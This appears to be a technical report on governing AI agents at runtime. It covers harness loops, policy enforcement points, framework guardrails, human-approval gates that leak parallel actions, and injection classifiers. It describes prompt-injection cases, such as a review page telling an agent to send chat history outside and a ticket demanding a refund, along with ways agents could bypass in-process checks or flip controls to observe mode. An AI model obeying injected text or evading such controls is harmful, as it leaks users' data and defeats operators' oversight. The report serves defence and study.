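# Technical controls for governing the behaviour of AI agents

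## How AI agents act and where their actions can be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action and other software carries it out. Organisations use agents to write code, answer support tickets, query databases and prepare reports. An agent can change files and send messages without a person approving each step, so whoever runs one usually wants software to limit its actions while it works. Training affects which actions the model tends to choose, and technical controls then inspect, restrict or block the actions it has chosen.

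### The agent loop

The software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most agents follow much the same cycle.

The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools with the arguments each one takes, some facts about the local environment, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function or service with given arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the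 final answer may be the least important result. For example, a coding agent's main product is the files it has edited.

The model only outputs text, and the harness turns that text into an action, so other software can always intervene before the action runs. A built-in weakness of this loop is that whatever a tool returns becomes part of the next prompt, which lets a web page or a customer's letter affect what the model chooses next. When such text contains instructions from someone other than the agent's user or operator, security researchers call it prompt injection.

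An office assistant might have two tools, one that reads customer files and one that sends email. Its operator forbids it to email anyone outside the company once it has read a confidential file. An employee asks it to summarise a customer's account and send the summary to the customer's accountant. The model proposes a file read, and the harness runs it and adds the confidential file to the model's context. The model then proposes an email to the accountant's outside address. Unless something stops the email, the harness sends it, and the employee gets a short message saying the summary is on its way. The two calls and their results are internal actions, meaning steps between the request and the final answer. Memory writes and handovers to other agents are also internal actions.

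Neither call breaks the rule by itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses nearly the same case to argue that many of the violations organisations care about are properties of sequences, so inspecting a single step cannot reveal them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) argues that the right to open a document need not include the right to transmit it. The problem is much older than agents. In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, described "putting strings on information", as when a tax adviser may receive a client's income figures but may not pass them to a mailing-list firm. Saltzer and Schroeder found few computer systems that could enforce such restrictions, and those only partly. One of them, ADEPT, labelled every output file with the highest classification among the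 inputs.

### Why a rule in the prompt enforces nothing

The easiest way to apply the operator's rule is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request to the model. According to Kaptein and colleagues, an agent instructed never to email customer data without approval is less likely to do so. But the model may ignore the instruction, misread it, or follow injected text that contradicts it. Nothing then prevents the email, because the instruction only influences the model's choice, and the harness executes whatever the model chooses. In Kaptein and colleagues' formal treatment, prompts change the probabilities of different execution paths (the ordered lists of steps an agent may take) without evaluating any of them.

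Codex tells the model about its restrictions and enforces them separately with a sandbox. Before the user's message, the harness inserts a message that describes the sandbox: which folders the agent may write to, what network access it has, and when it should ask the user. The sandbox would restrict the agent even without this message. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails. The prompt may contain rules for those tools, but the sandbox doesn't enforce them.

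### Where a check can sit

Many of those outside tools connect to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software kits. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the agent application acts as a host and runs one or more clients, which exchange messages with servers that offer tools. The protocol is stateless, so each request is complete in itself. The host keeps the full conversation history and is responsible for security boundaries. Since July 2026, requests over HTTP must also name their method and tool in the headers. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains that this lets a gateway, a proxy that carries an agent's traffic to models or tools, route and meter the requests.

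Under this design, the mail server, or a gateway in front of it, receives a well-formed request from the office assistant to send one email. The request does not show which file the assistant opened a minute earlier. A check at the gateway can take that file into account only if the gateway recorded the read itself or the harness passes the information along.

The same email looks different at each place where it could be checked. The table lists these places in order, moving outward from the model. The middle rows draw on *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026), which compares what four such positions can carry. The row for the kernel, the core of the operating system, draws on *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026).

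| Place of the check | What reaches it | The assistant's email there |
|---|---|---|
| Around the model call (a content filter, which judges text) | The prompt and the model's output | A proposed call, as text |
| Inside the agent's process (a wrapper around each tool function) | Every argument and the tool's definition, but no network target | Recipient, subject and body |
| At a hook, where the harness calls outside code before or after a step | The tool name and input that the harness reports | Recipient, subject and body, if the harness reports them |
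| At a gateway in front of an MCP server | Tool name and arguments | One request to the mail tool |
| At a proxy on the network path | The destination and the top-level fields of the request body | A web request to the mail provider |
| In the operating-system kernel | Files opened, processes started, connections made | A network connection, without its content |

A control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed, and Toyoda and colleagues start their measurements from this limit. A gateway receives tool requests in full detail, but it receives nothing when the harness starts a tool as a local process or the agent's code opens a network connection directly. The kernel handles nearly everything the agent's processes do, but monitoring there produces records that lack payload content and are mixed with the activity of unrelated programs. The position with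 the widest coverage therefore has the least information about what an action means. Toyoda and colleagues distinguish 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, and no position below or above the harness covers all of them equally well.

### How a check is built

A check has two parts. The enforcement point is the place in the software where an action can be stopped before it takes effect. The decision point applies the operator's rules, called the policy, and returns "allow" or "deny". The *PEP* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same division for requests to access a protected object. Separating the two lets several enforcement points share one decision point.

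One example is Oathpost, a governance system that Shaw built and tested. When an agent proposes a tool call, the enforcement point sends the decision point a description of it: the organisation, the caller's role and identity, the tool, its arguments, the destination, and a few counts of recent calls. The decision point evaluates every rule for that role and returns a verdict on each, plus an overall answer. It may also require changes to the arguments, such as removing an access key. Before answering, it writes a record, and a call without one is an evidence gap. Each record contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous one, so that later tampering can be detected.

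That description has no field for files the agent has already read, which the assistant's email rule would need. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds this context through a monitor that gives the policy engine a representation of the execution so far along with the proposed action. In the paper's example, the monitor blocks an email before it is sent. The caller gets an explanation of the refusal, which the loop can add to the next prompt, and the model may then look for another way to finish the task. This is useful if the model asks the employee for a different recipient, but Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push an agent onto paths that nobody anticipated.

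### Observing and enforcing

Operators often run a new policy in observe mode first. The decision point evaluates each action and records the result, but the action goes ahead regardless. In enforce mode, only allowed actions proceed. Oathpost's decision point takes the mode from the policy and ignores any mode the caller claims. Otherwise, a faulty or manipulated agent could put itself in observe mode.

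Observation is also useful in a system that enforces rules. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates mediation, where the system is present and evaluates an action, from enforcement, where it blocks or changes the action. A system that is present only where it might block an action misses context it needs for later decisions. In the office assistant example, the file read is permitted, but unless the system records it, the later email looks harmless.

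Observing an action does not undo it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel to open a file or start a process, for example, and evaluates each one before the kernel executes it. Other monitors observe the same events and react afterwards. A late reaction may still allow a file on a local disk to be repaired, but it cannot recall a sent email. Saltzer and Schroeder considered reliable recording as a substitute for prevention and compared it to a good padlock on a flimsy cabinet, which at least shows the owner that someone broke in. They doubted that it would work on computers, where an intruder can erase the damage that would reveal the break-in.

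### When no decision is available

If the decision point crashes, times out or cannot interpret a request, a fail-closed control refuses the action, while a fail-open control lets it proceed, usually with an alert. The reason to choose fail-open is availability, since under a fail-closed policy an outage of one service stops every agent that depends on it. Oathpost fails open with an alert by default, even in enforce mode. If an operator turns on enforcement without changing that default, forbidden actions are blocked only while the decision point is working.

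In five of the 1,360 generated cases in Shaw's tests, one enforcement point could not convert an argument value and never consulted the decision point. In fail-closed sessions, it refused the call but left no decision record. In fail-open sessions, it did not stop the call, and only a counter of evidence gaps went up.

Fail-closed looks like the better choice for the assistant's email, because a leaked file may do much more harm than a delayed summary. Fail-open could easily be better for a read-only search tool, which is a reason to set the fail mode separately for different kinds of action.

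### Complete mediation

In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied computers shared by people with different security clearances, assuming that any of them might write a hostile program. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The report applied these requirements to a commercial system, GCOS III. The system's hardware kept user programs inside their own memory, but suspended that check whenever the supervisor program worked on a user's behalf. The supervisor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which made it far too large to be a reference monitor itself.

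The second of these requirements is that the system must check every access to every object, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. They were also skeptical of relying on stored approvals, which become outdated when someone's authority changes.

Agents make these requirements harder to meet. Checks that run inside the agent's own process are weak on tamper resistance because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, an agent that can write code could in principle write code that bypasses them. When a language model acts as the judge, as it does in *AgentBouncer* for system calls that the preset rules do not cover, the check is too large to test completely in Anderson's sense. It is also harder to ensure that checks run every time. Zhou and Zhang observe that a single agent action may trigger effects across tools, other agents and external services, so a check on the first call does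 not necessarily cover those effects.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) assumes complete mediation, meaning that every effect passes through the paper's control first. The control works only if someone makes that assumption true. An operator can place the control at the single point where the framework (the programming library for building agents) invokes tools, but this relies on developers routing every call through that point. A code scanner can find some accidental exceptions but cannot follow calls inside third-party libraries. Kernel or network limits that let tool processes reach only the control give a stronger guarantee, but they take more work to integrate and protect only the channels they cover.

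Claims of completeness deserve some suspicion, even when made in good faith. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that puts tool checks in the kernel, claimed to mediate all 123 paths. Its author later rebuilt the test, found a check on 43 of 59 reachable paths, and withdrew the claim. The author now claims complete mediation only for tool calls and one other named interface.

### Three questions for comparing controls

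A control has good access to an agent's internal actions if it receives tool calls, tool results, memory writes and handovers, with their arguments, before they take effect, and keeps enough of the execution path to connect them. For the office assistant, the control would have to receive both the file read and the email, but a filter on the final reply receives neither.

Another consideration is whether an operator can reuse the same rule on other systems. A company may run a coding agent from one supplier and an office assistant that it built itself, and would rather not write the email rule twice. The rule should be defined outside any one framework and lead to the same decision wherever an action appears. A shared policy file is not enough, because an enforcement point may drop an argument or alter a host name before it requests a decision, and the decision point then evaluates a different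 action from the one the agent proposed.

The last question is whether one team can oversee the control centrally. This requires a control plane, a central service that stores policies, distributes them to many agents and collects their records. An agent's developers should not be able to switch off its rules without the team noticing, and the team should be able to find agents and calls that are missing from the records. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank where an information barrier separates an advisory agent from a trading agent. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal, hands a task to the trading agent and gets back an answer that may contain related information. Each agent has kept to its permissions, and only someone with both agents' records could discover the breach.

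## Rules built into agent frameworks

An agent framework runs the agent's loop and carries out most of its tool calls, so it is a convenient place to attach an operator's rules. The developer writes an ordinary function and registers it with the framework, which calls it at a fixed point in the loop. A callback runs when a certain event occurs, and middleware is a bundle of callbacks that can share data. A tool wrapper replaces a tool and determines whether the original runs.

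### What a rule receives and what it can do

LangChain's *Custom middleware* describes six hooks in this widely used framework. Four run at set points: before the agent starts, before each model call, after each model response, and after the agent finishes. They receive the agent's state, which includes the messages so far, and can change it or send the loop straight to its end, to the tools or back to the model. The other two hooks wrap each model call and each tool call. A wrapper receives the request and a handler, the function that carries it out. It can call the handler once, call it several times to retry, or never call it, in which case the model or tool doesn't run.

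Middleware can also add its own fields to the state that last throughout the agent's execution. The office assistant's email rule needs such a field. A wrapper around the file tool could set it when the tool returns a confidential file. When the model later proposes an email, the middleware checks the field and the recipient's address. If the email would break the rule, the middleware returns a refusal to the model without calling the handler. The operator's code still has to recognise the file as confidential, perhaps from a label in the result.

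When several pieces of middleware wrap a tool call, the first in the list is outermost. LangChain advises putting critical middleware first, but an outermost rule checks the call before the inner wrappers run, so one of them could change the recipient after the rule has approved the call. A rule that checks the final arguments should therefore be innermost, at the end of the list. LangChain also advises developers not to let middleware errors crash the agent. Security rules need care here, because code that catches its own error and then runs the tool anyway fails open.

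Other frameworks offer much the same controls around a tool call. The table compares LangChain with OpenAI's Agents SDK, based on OpenAI's *Guardrails*, and with TanStack AI, based on TanStack's list of hooks.

| Framework | Before a tool runs, a rule can | After it has run, a rule can |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Run, skip or retry the call, or change the request | Change the result and update the agent's state |
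| OpenAI Agents SDK | Allow the call, refuse it with a message, or stop the run | Keep the result, replace it with a message, or stop the run |
| TanStack AI | Change the input, skip the tool, or stop the run | Read or replace the result |

Refusing a tool call with a message lets the agent continue, while stopping the run leaves the task unfinished. Replacing a tool's result only limits what the model reads next, because the tool has already acted.

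### Which agents and calls a guardrail covers

Two of the three kinds of guardrail in OpenAI's SDK never receive tool calls. Input guardrails check the user's request and run only for the first agent in a workflow, while output guardrails check the final answer and run only for the agent that produces it. In the office assistant's case, neither would receive the file or the email.

By default, an input guardrail runs alongside the agent to save time, and OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail trips. The resulting error stops the run but does not undo what those tools did, such as sending an email. Developers can instead make the guardrail finish before the first model call, which OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

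Tool guardrails are the third kind, and they suit the email rule better. A developer attaches them to a particular tool, and they run before and after every call to it. They cover only function tools, which the developer defines for the agent. They don't cover OpenAI's hosted tools or the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files. OpenAI adds that handovers between agents skip tool guardrails, and that developers can't set them directly on an agent acting as another agent's tool.

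OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. For the assistant, that means one guardrail on the results of the file tool and another on the arguments of the email tool. Each example in OpenAI's documentation checks a single call or result, so the developer would also have to pass the first guardrail's result to the second.

### AgentSpec: writing the rule as a rule

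In all these frameworks the rules are program code, which a compliance officer may be unable to read. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) proposes a small language for writing rules separately from that code. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (conditions that must all be true) and an enforcement (the response). The trigger can be an action about to run, a change in the agent's surroundings, or the end of the task. The response can be to stop, ask the user, run a preset action, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it reconsider.

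The office assistant's rule would look like this:

```
rule @no_outside_email_after_confidential_read
trigger
  SendEmail
check
  recipient_is_outside_company
  has_read_confidential_file
enforce
  stop
end
```

Each condition is a function p(u, τ), where u is the user's request and τ is the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions so far. When the trigger event occurs at step i, the agent violates the rule if p(u, τᵢ) is true for every condition p. The first condition checks the address in the proposed call, and the second checks whether an earlier read in the trajectory returned a confidential file.

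With `stop` enforcement, the whole task ends. `user_inspection` would ask the employee, who could then approve an email that the operator has forbidden. `llm_self_examine` lets the model try again, and the model might give the summary to the employee instead.

Someone still has to write the two conditions as Python functions, which is most of the difficulty. The trigger would miss an email sent by a script if the assistant also had a general tool for running code, because the script would raise the event for that tool and not `SendEmail`. For code tools, Wang and colleagues wrote conditions that inspect the program's source before it runs. They call this method an initial safeguard, and it doesn't trace how data moves through the program.

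Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions. Their published counts add up to 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The rate rises to 91% if two categories, with 58 attempts in total, are left out because inspection showed that the agent's code didn't contain the risk being tested. Reviewers also judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The results are good evidence that rules can express known risks, but because the team wrote the rules from the dataset's own risk descriptions, they are weak evidence about risks nobody has described yet.

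The rules stopped an agent controlling a robotic arm from completing any hazardous task in any of the ten hazard categories, but its completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a whole task took 10 to 25 seconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less reliable. They caught 87% of the risky code, and some worked only for the files named in the examples o1 had received. When o1 was asked to prevent unsafe pouring, it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

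### Asking a person

Several frameworks have a built-in way to ask a person before a tool runs. LangChain provides approval middleware that checks each proposed tool call against a policy. If the call needs review, the middleware interrupts the run, and the framework saves the agent's state so the run can resume later. The reviewer can approve the call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer in the tool's place. For example, a reviewer could edit a call that sends an email so that it goes to an address inside the company. According to LangChain's reference, the middleware acts after the model replies and before any tool runs, and it combines several pending approvals into one request.

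In OpenAI's SDK, the developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model proposes a call to that tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing it, and returns a list of pending calls and a saved state to the application. The application approves or rejects each call and resumes the same run, possibly much later. Unlike the input and output guardrails, this approval step also works after a handover or inside a nested agent. Strands Agents, a third framework, has a handler that lets allowed or trusted calls through and refers the rest to a person.

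Reviewers who get too many approval requests may stop reading them. Even attentive reviewers depend on the software to pause the agent until they decide.

### What "paused", "rejected", "cancelled" and "timed out" guarantee

*Stop Means Stop*, published in July 2026, tests whether agent frameworks stop actions when they are supposed to. It starts from four guarantees an operator would reasonably expect: nothing that needs approval runs during a pause, a rejected action never runs, no action runs twice after a resume, and nothing further takes effect once the caller learns of a cancellation or timeout. Vendors mostly imply these guarantees without promising them. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes its approval mechanism as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input".

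The tests cover six frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Each test runs a minimal workflow that uses plain functions instead of a live model to carry out the agent's steps. A log records whether each action ran before, during or after the pause, and how many times. The plan is fixed in advance, so any failure comes from the framework, not a model's choice. CrewAI requests human input only after a tool has run, so it has no approval gate to test.

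| Control | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Paused for approval | A parallel action ran during the pause in all five frameworks that have a gate |
| Rejected | In the same five, the parallel action had already run, so the rejection came too late |
| Resumed after approval | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action from before the pause; LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI did not |
| Cancelled | Tools on a separate worker thread still took effect in all five Python frameworks; in LangGraph's JavaScript version, ordinary asynchronous tools did too |
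| Timed out | Actions landed late in both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework; CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished; LlamaIndex passed |

OpenAI's SDK cleanly cancels asynchronous tools that time out, but it doesn't allow a timeout on a synchronous tool because it couldn't interrupt one. In the tested versions, LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout setting for a whole run, so the test imposed a deadline from outside the frameworks.

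The approval failure is limited to actions that run in parallel with the one awaiting approval. Suppose the office assistant could also update customer records, and the model proposes an email and a record update in the same reply. The framework holds the email for approval, but the update is on a parallel branch and goes ahead. An employee who rejects the request believes that nothing has happened, when the record has already changed.

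In a test of 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval gate ran while the workflow was paused for approval. None of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch ran early, and neither did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. A faster reviewer would not prevent the early actions, because the framework finishes parallel actions in the same step before it returns control to anyone who could reject them.

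The paper also reports 1,200 runs in which live models produced the plan, with four models attempting each of three tasks 100 times. Of these runs, 215 leaked: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. Whenever a model put the sensitive call and a harmless one in the same reply, the harness ran a LangGraph workflow with the approval pause on one branch and the sensitive action on another, and the run leaked. The 215 leaks therefore depend on that layout, and a developer who puts the action behind its own gate would avoid them. GPT-4o leaked at similar rates on two other runtimes, in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

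These tasks were also the most likely to produce a leak. On an independent customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude made 71 batches of calls that included a sensitive call, and no batch paired the sensitive call with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined two sensitive writes in nine of its 52 batches. Given five jobs that each need two actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it issued both actions at once in all 500 runs. How often such combinations occur in everyday use therefore depends heavily on the task. It also depends on what the agent reads. When a support ticket contained an injected instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o produced the dangerous combination in 95 of 100 runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

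Public issue trackers contain 13 reports of related failures, mostly repeated actions and missing support for several simultaneous approvals. None describes an action that ran while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. The paper suggests that operators may not notice when this happens, which is plausible, but how often it happens is unknown.

The result of the LangGraph tests may not apply to LangChain's approval middleware, because the middleware interrupts before any tool runs, while the tests placed a lower-level interrupt inside one of several parallel branches. According to LangChain's reference, automatically approved tools execute immediately, but it is unclear whether they wait when another call in the same reply needs review.

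### An external gate as a repair

*Stop Means Stop* argues that a framework with parallel branches has three options when an action needs approval. It can make every branch wait and lose the speed of parallelism. It can let some actions through while the approval is pending. Or it can send each action to a component outside the parallel schedule, which releases the action only when no decision is pending on it. That component could be part of the framework, but the paper puts it in a separate process, called SoundGate, so that one gate can serve several frameworks.

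A short wrapper around each tool requests permission from SoundGate before acting. The request identifies the run, gives the action a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action, and indicates whether the action needs approval. SoundGate refuses the action if someone has cancelled the run, if it has already released an action with that key in the same run, or if a person has rejected the action. Otherwise, it holds the action if it needs approval and releases it if not. The wrapper performs the action only after SoundGate releases it. A tool still running after a cancellation can continue to compute, but SoundGate refuses its request to act.

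This fixes the pause only for actions the operator has marked as needing approval. In the customer-record example, SoundGate would release the update during the pause unless the update was also marked. OpenAI's documentation suggests that marking both tools inside the SDK should also hold both calls, so SoundGate's clearer contribution there is blocking late actions from cancelled runs.

When every sensitive action was marked and routed through the gate, none of the same 1,200 live runs leaked. In 20 customer-service tasks with immediate approval, SoundGate released all 20 writes and added a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds to each, with a maximum of 3.3. The tasks lasted about 37 seconds. Saving every decision to disk before replying raises the median delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. That is still short compared with the time a person takes to decide, though it could matter for an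 agent that makes many quick local changes.

These rules depend on complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its actions take effect unchecked and without warning. With network limits, the same mistake causes a connection error, which someone is likely to notice.

SoundGate also does not check whether an action is a good idea. An approved email to the wrong accountant still goes out, so an operator also needs rules like AgentSpec's. But even a perfectly written rule inside a framework doesn't stop that framework from running a permitted action at the wrong time. Temporal is an engine that records completed steps so that it need not repeat them. In the paper's tests, moving the agent to Temporal prevented repeated actions, but a parallel action still ran during the pause.

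### Do the rules have to be rewritten and redeployed?

Rules built into an agent framework cover only part of what an agent does. A rule on a function tool gets the full arguments and the result, and in LangChain it can also use the agent's history. But it gets nothing from a hosted tool that skips the guardrail path, and it cannot follow what a tool's own process does after the call starts. Sellers of controls outside the framework often overstate this coverage when they argue that framework rules cover enough, but that teams must rewrite them for each framework and redeploy the agent for each change. Arcjet, a security vendor, sells remotely managed rules that have the same gap: its *OpenAI Agents agent guard* lists hosted tools among the things its adapters leave out. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends independent limits on files, networks and identities.

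Governance rules attach at different points in different agent frameworks. Awesome Copilot, a collection of guidance for coding agents, gives a different point for each of five frameworks, including a decorator on the tool in PydanticAI, a callback before the run in CrewAI and a registration hook in AutoGen. Arcjet needs two adapters for OpenAI's SDK alone, a JavaScript one that wraps the function that invokes a tool and a Python one that adds a tool guardrail.

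The code that attaches rules to a framework can be short. SoundGate's Python wrapper is 22 lines long and nearly the same across four frameworks, with only its placement changing. Finding every tool that needs the wrapper takes more work. A developer can also connect AgentSpec's rules to another framework's events without rewriting the rules, as long as the tool names and conditions match. Portable policy manifests try to standardise those names and conditions.

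Rules tied to a framework may also need rework when the framework changes. Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on an internal function of LangChain 0.3.13 and described how to attach it to Microsoft's AutoGen. AutoGen is now in maintenance and Microsoft Agent Framework is its successor, so anyone who attached AgentSpec to AutoGen would now need a new integration.

Whether changing a rule requires redeploying the agent depends on where the rule is stored. A LangChain developer lists the middleware in the code that creates the agent, so changing a rule there requires a new release. OpenAI's cookbook on agent governance moves the policy into an installable package, which lets several agents share one version, although each still has to install updates. With Arcjet, the code contains only a wrapper and an action name such as "email.sent", and the matching policy can come from Arcjet's service.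 Changing that policy may not require a new release if the wrapper is already around the right tool.

Framework rules can check the arguments and results of tool calls that the framework runs itself, and can take earlier steps into account, but they don't cover hosted tools, some handovers, or what a tool does in its own process. A team can reuse a rule's logic on another framework if it writes and maintains new code to connect the rule there. Central oversight requires a shared package or a remote policy service, which the framework does not supply, and a way to confirm that every developer has connected it.

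## Content filters and model-based checks

Some framework rules depend on classifying text. The office assistant's email rule, for example, works only if a check identifies the customer's file as confidential. A content filter can do this by matching patterns or running a trained classifier, and a second language model can evaluate a whole proposed action. Operators run these checks on the user's request, tool-call arguments, tool results or the final answer.

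### Pattern matching

The simplest filters search text for fixed patterns, usually written as regular expressions, a compact notation for sequences of characters. One expression might match sixteen digits in groups of four, as on a payment card. The filter can block the whole text or redact only the match. Toyoda and colleagues mention Presidio, which finds and redacts sensitive content in data passing between an agent and its tools. Patterns can also apply to actions. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), an agent writes its own filters as short Python functions. One takes the user's request and the proposed action, looks for eight kinds of privacy violation, and returns true if it finds one.

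Patterns are fast, give the same result for the same input, and suit data with a fixed format. In the office assistant's email, a pattern could find an account number or an email address outside the company. It would not find a sentence saying that the customer is about to miss a loan payment, which may be more confidential than the account number.

Within those limits, patterns can compete with more elaborate filters. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven classifiers on legal contracts, where the other party might insert instructions for an AI reviewer. Five regular expressions caught 22% of the planted instructions and flagged at most 0.3% of clean contracts. None of the classifiers did better on both measures, and the worst flagged over 90% of clean contracts.

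### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples. It gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to belong to a category such as hate speech or prompt injection. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter flags every text that scores above it.

The best-known early filters were made for chatbots in 2023. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to sort prompts and responses into categories of harm. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets developers use a dedicated language to define a series of checks around the model call. Microsoft's *Competitive Comparison*, which promotes the company's own governance toolkit, claims that NeMo does not govern tool calls, but Toyoda and colleagues list execution checks among NeMo's features.

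Filters built for chat can miss most harmful tool calls. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and a similar filter, Qwen3Guard, on calls from several agent benchmarks. They caught 81% and 85% of the unsafe calls, respectively, in AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful, but only 22% and 2% in AgentDojo, where the user's request is ordinary and the danger comes from an instruction planted in a tool result. A bank transfer to an attacker looks much like any other bank transfer, so a filter trained on harmful language finds little to flag.

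### False alarms and the threshold

Harmful calls are rare in ordinary use, which makes a filter's false alarms matter more than test scores suggest. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000

Only about one alert in 223 is real. Reviewing every alert for two minutes would take 67 hours of work a day. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless calls.

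If the filter blocks calls instead of raising alerts, it stops 2,000 legitimate actions a day. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. If each harmless call has a 2% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a task with 50 harmless calls has a 64% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

Raising the filter's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more harmful text. How much more it misses depends on how well its scores separate harmful from harmless text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), Liu found that PIGuard, an injection classifier from 2025, separates them badly on tool results. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught almost three-quarters of the injections in AgentDojo and flagged 20% of harmless results. With the threshold high enough to flag only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2% of the injections. No threshold makes PIGuard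 useful for screening 100,000 results a day with 10 injections among them. The default would raise about 20,000 false alarms a day and catch about seven injections, while the higher threshold would raise about 1,000 and catch one injection every five days.

Developers also choose different default balances between wrongly flagging harmless content and missing harmful content, which a single accuracy figure would not show. On the chat benchmarks in *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 5% of harmless items and missed 35% of harmful ones. Another filter, Aegis, wrongly flagged 19% and missed 17%.

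### Filters for the agent loop

By 2025 developers were combining several filters to cover more of the agent loop. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes an open-source system that Meta uses in production. It has three main scanners. PromptGuard 2 is a classifier that detects text intended to override a model's instructions. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to inspect the agent's reasoning for signs that it has departed from the user's goal. CodeShield checks the code the agent writes for insecure practices. Developers can add their own scanners as regular expressions or prompts.

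Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel-planning agent that loads a review page with a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside site. If PromptGuard flags the page, the system drops it before it enters the agent's context. If PromptGuard misses it, AlignmentCheck can still halt the run when the agent turns from planning the trip to summarising the chat. CodeShield checks for insecure code, such as an unsafe database query that a coding agent copies from a popular web page containing no attack.

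*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that LlamaFirewall cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.7% in Meta's own tests. One of its components, PromptGuard 2, did less well when *ActGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested it alone on AgentDyn, another set of agent tasks. PromptGuard 2 cut attack success only from 51% to 36%, though the agent completed about as many attack-free tasks as before. A classifier from the company ProtectAI cut attack success to 1.4%, but the agent using it completed fewer than 2% of the attack-free tasks.

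Liu's comparison is more useful for choosing a filter because it included none of Liu's own products and measured false alarms on the kind of text that agents receive. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a customer service simulation, without using a language model, so the tool results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted published attacks in the same data and ran fifteen detectors on both versions. The table shows five of the detectors.

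| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Injections caught in AgentDojo | Injections caught in τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82% | 100% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 74% | 91% |
| PromptGuard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69% | 58% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2% | 53% |
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10% |

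The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The last two use a threshold chosen to give 1% false alarms on the same test set. This slightly overstates the detectors' performance, because an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance.

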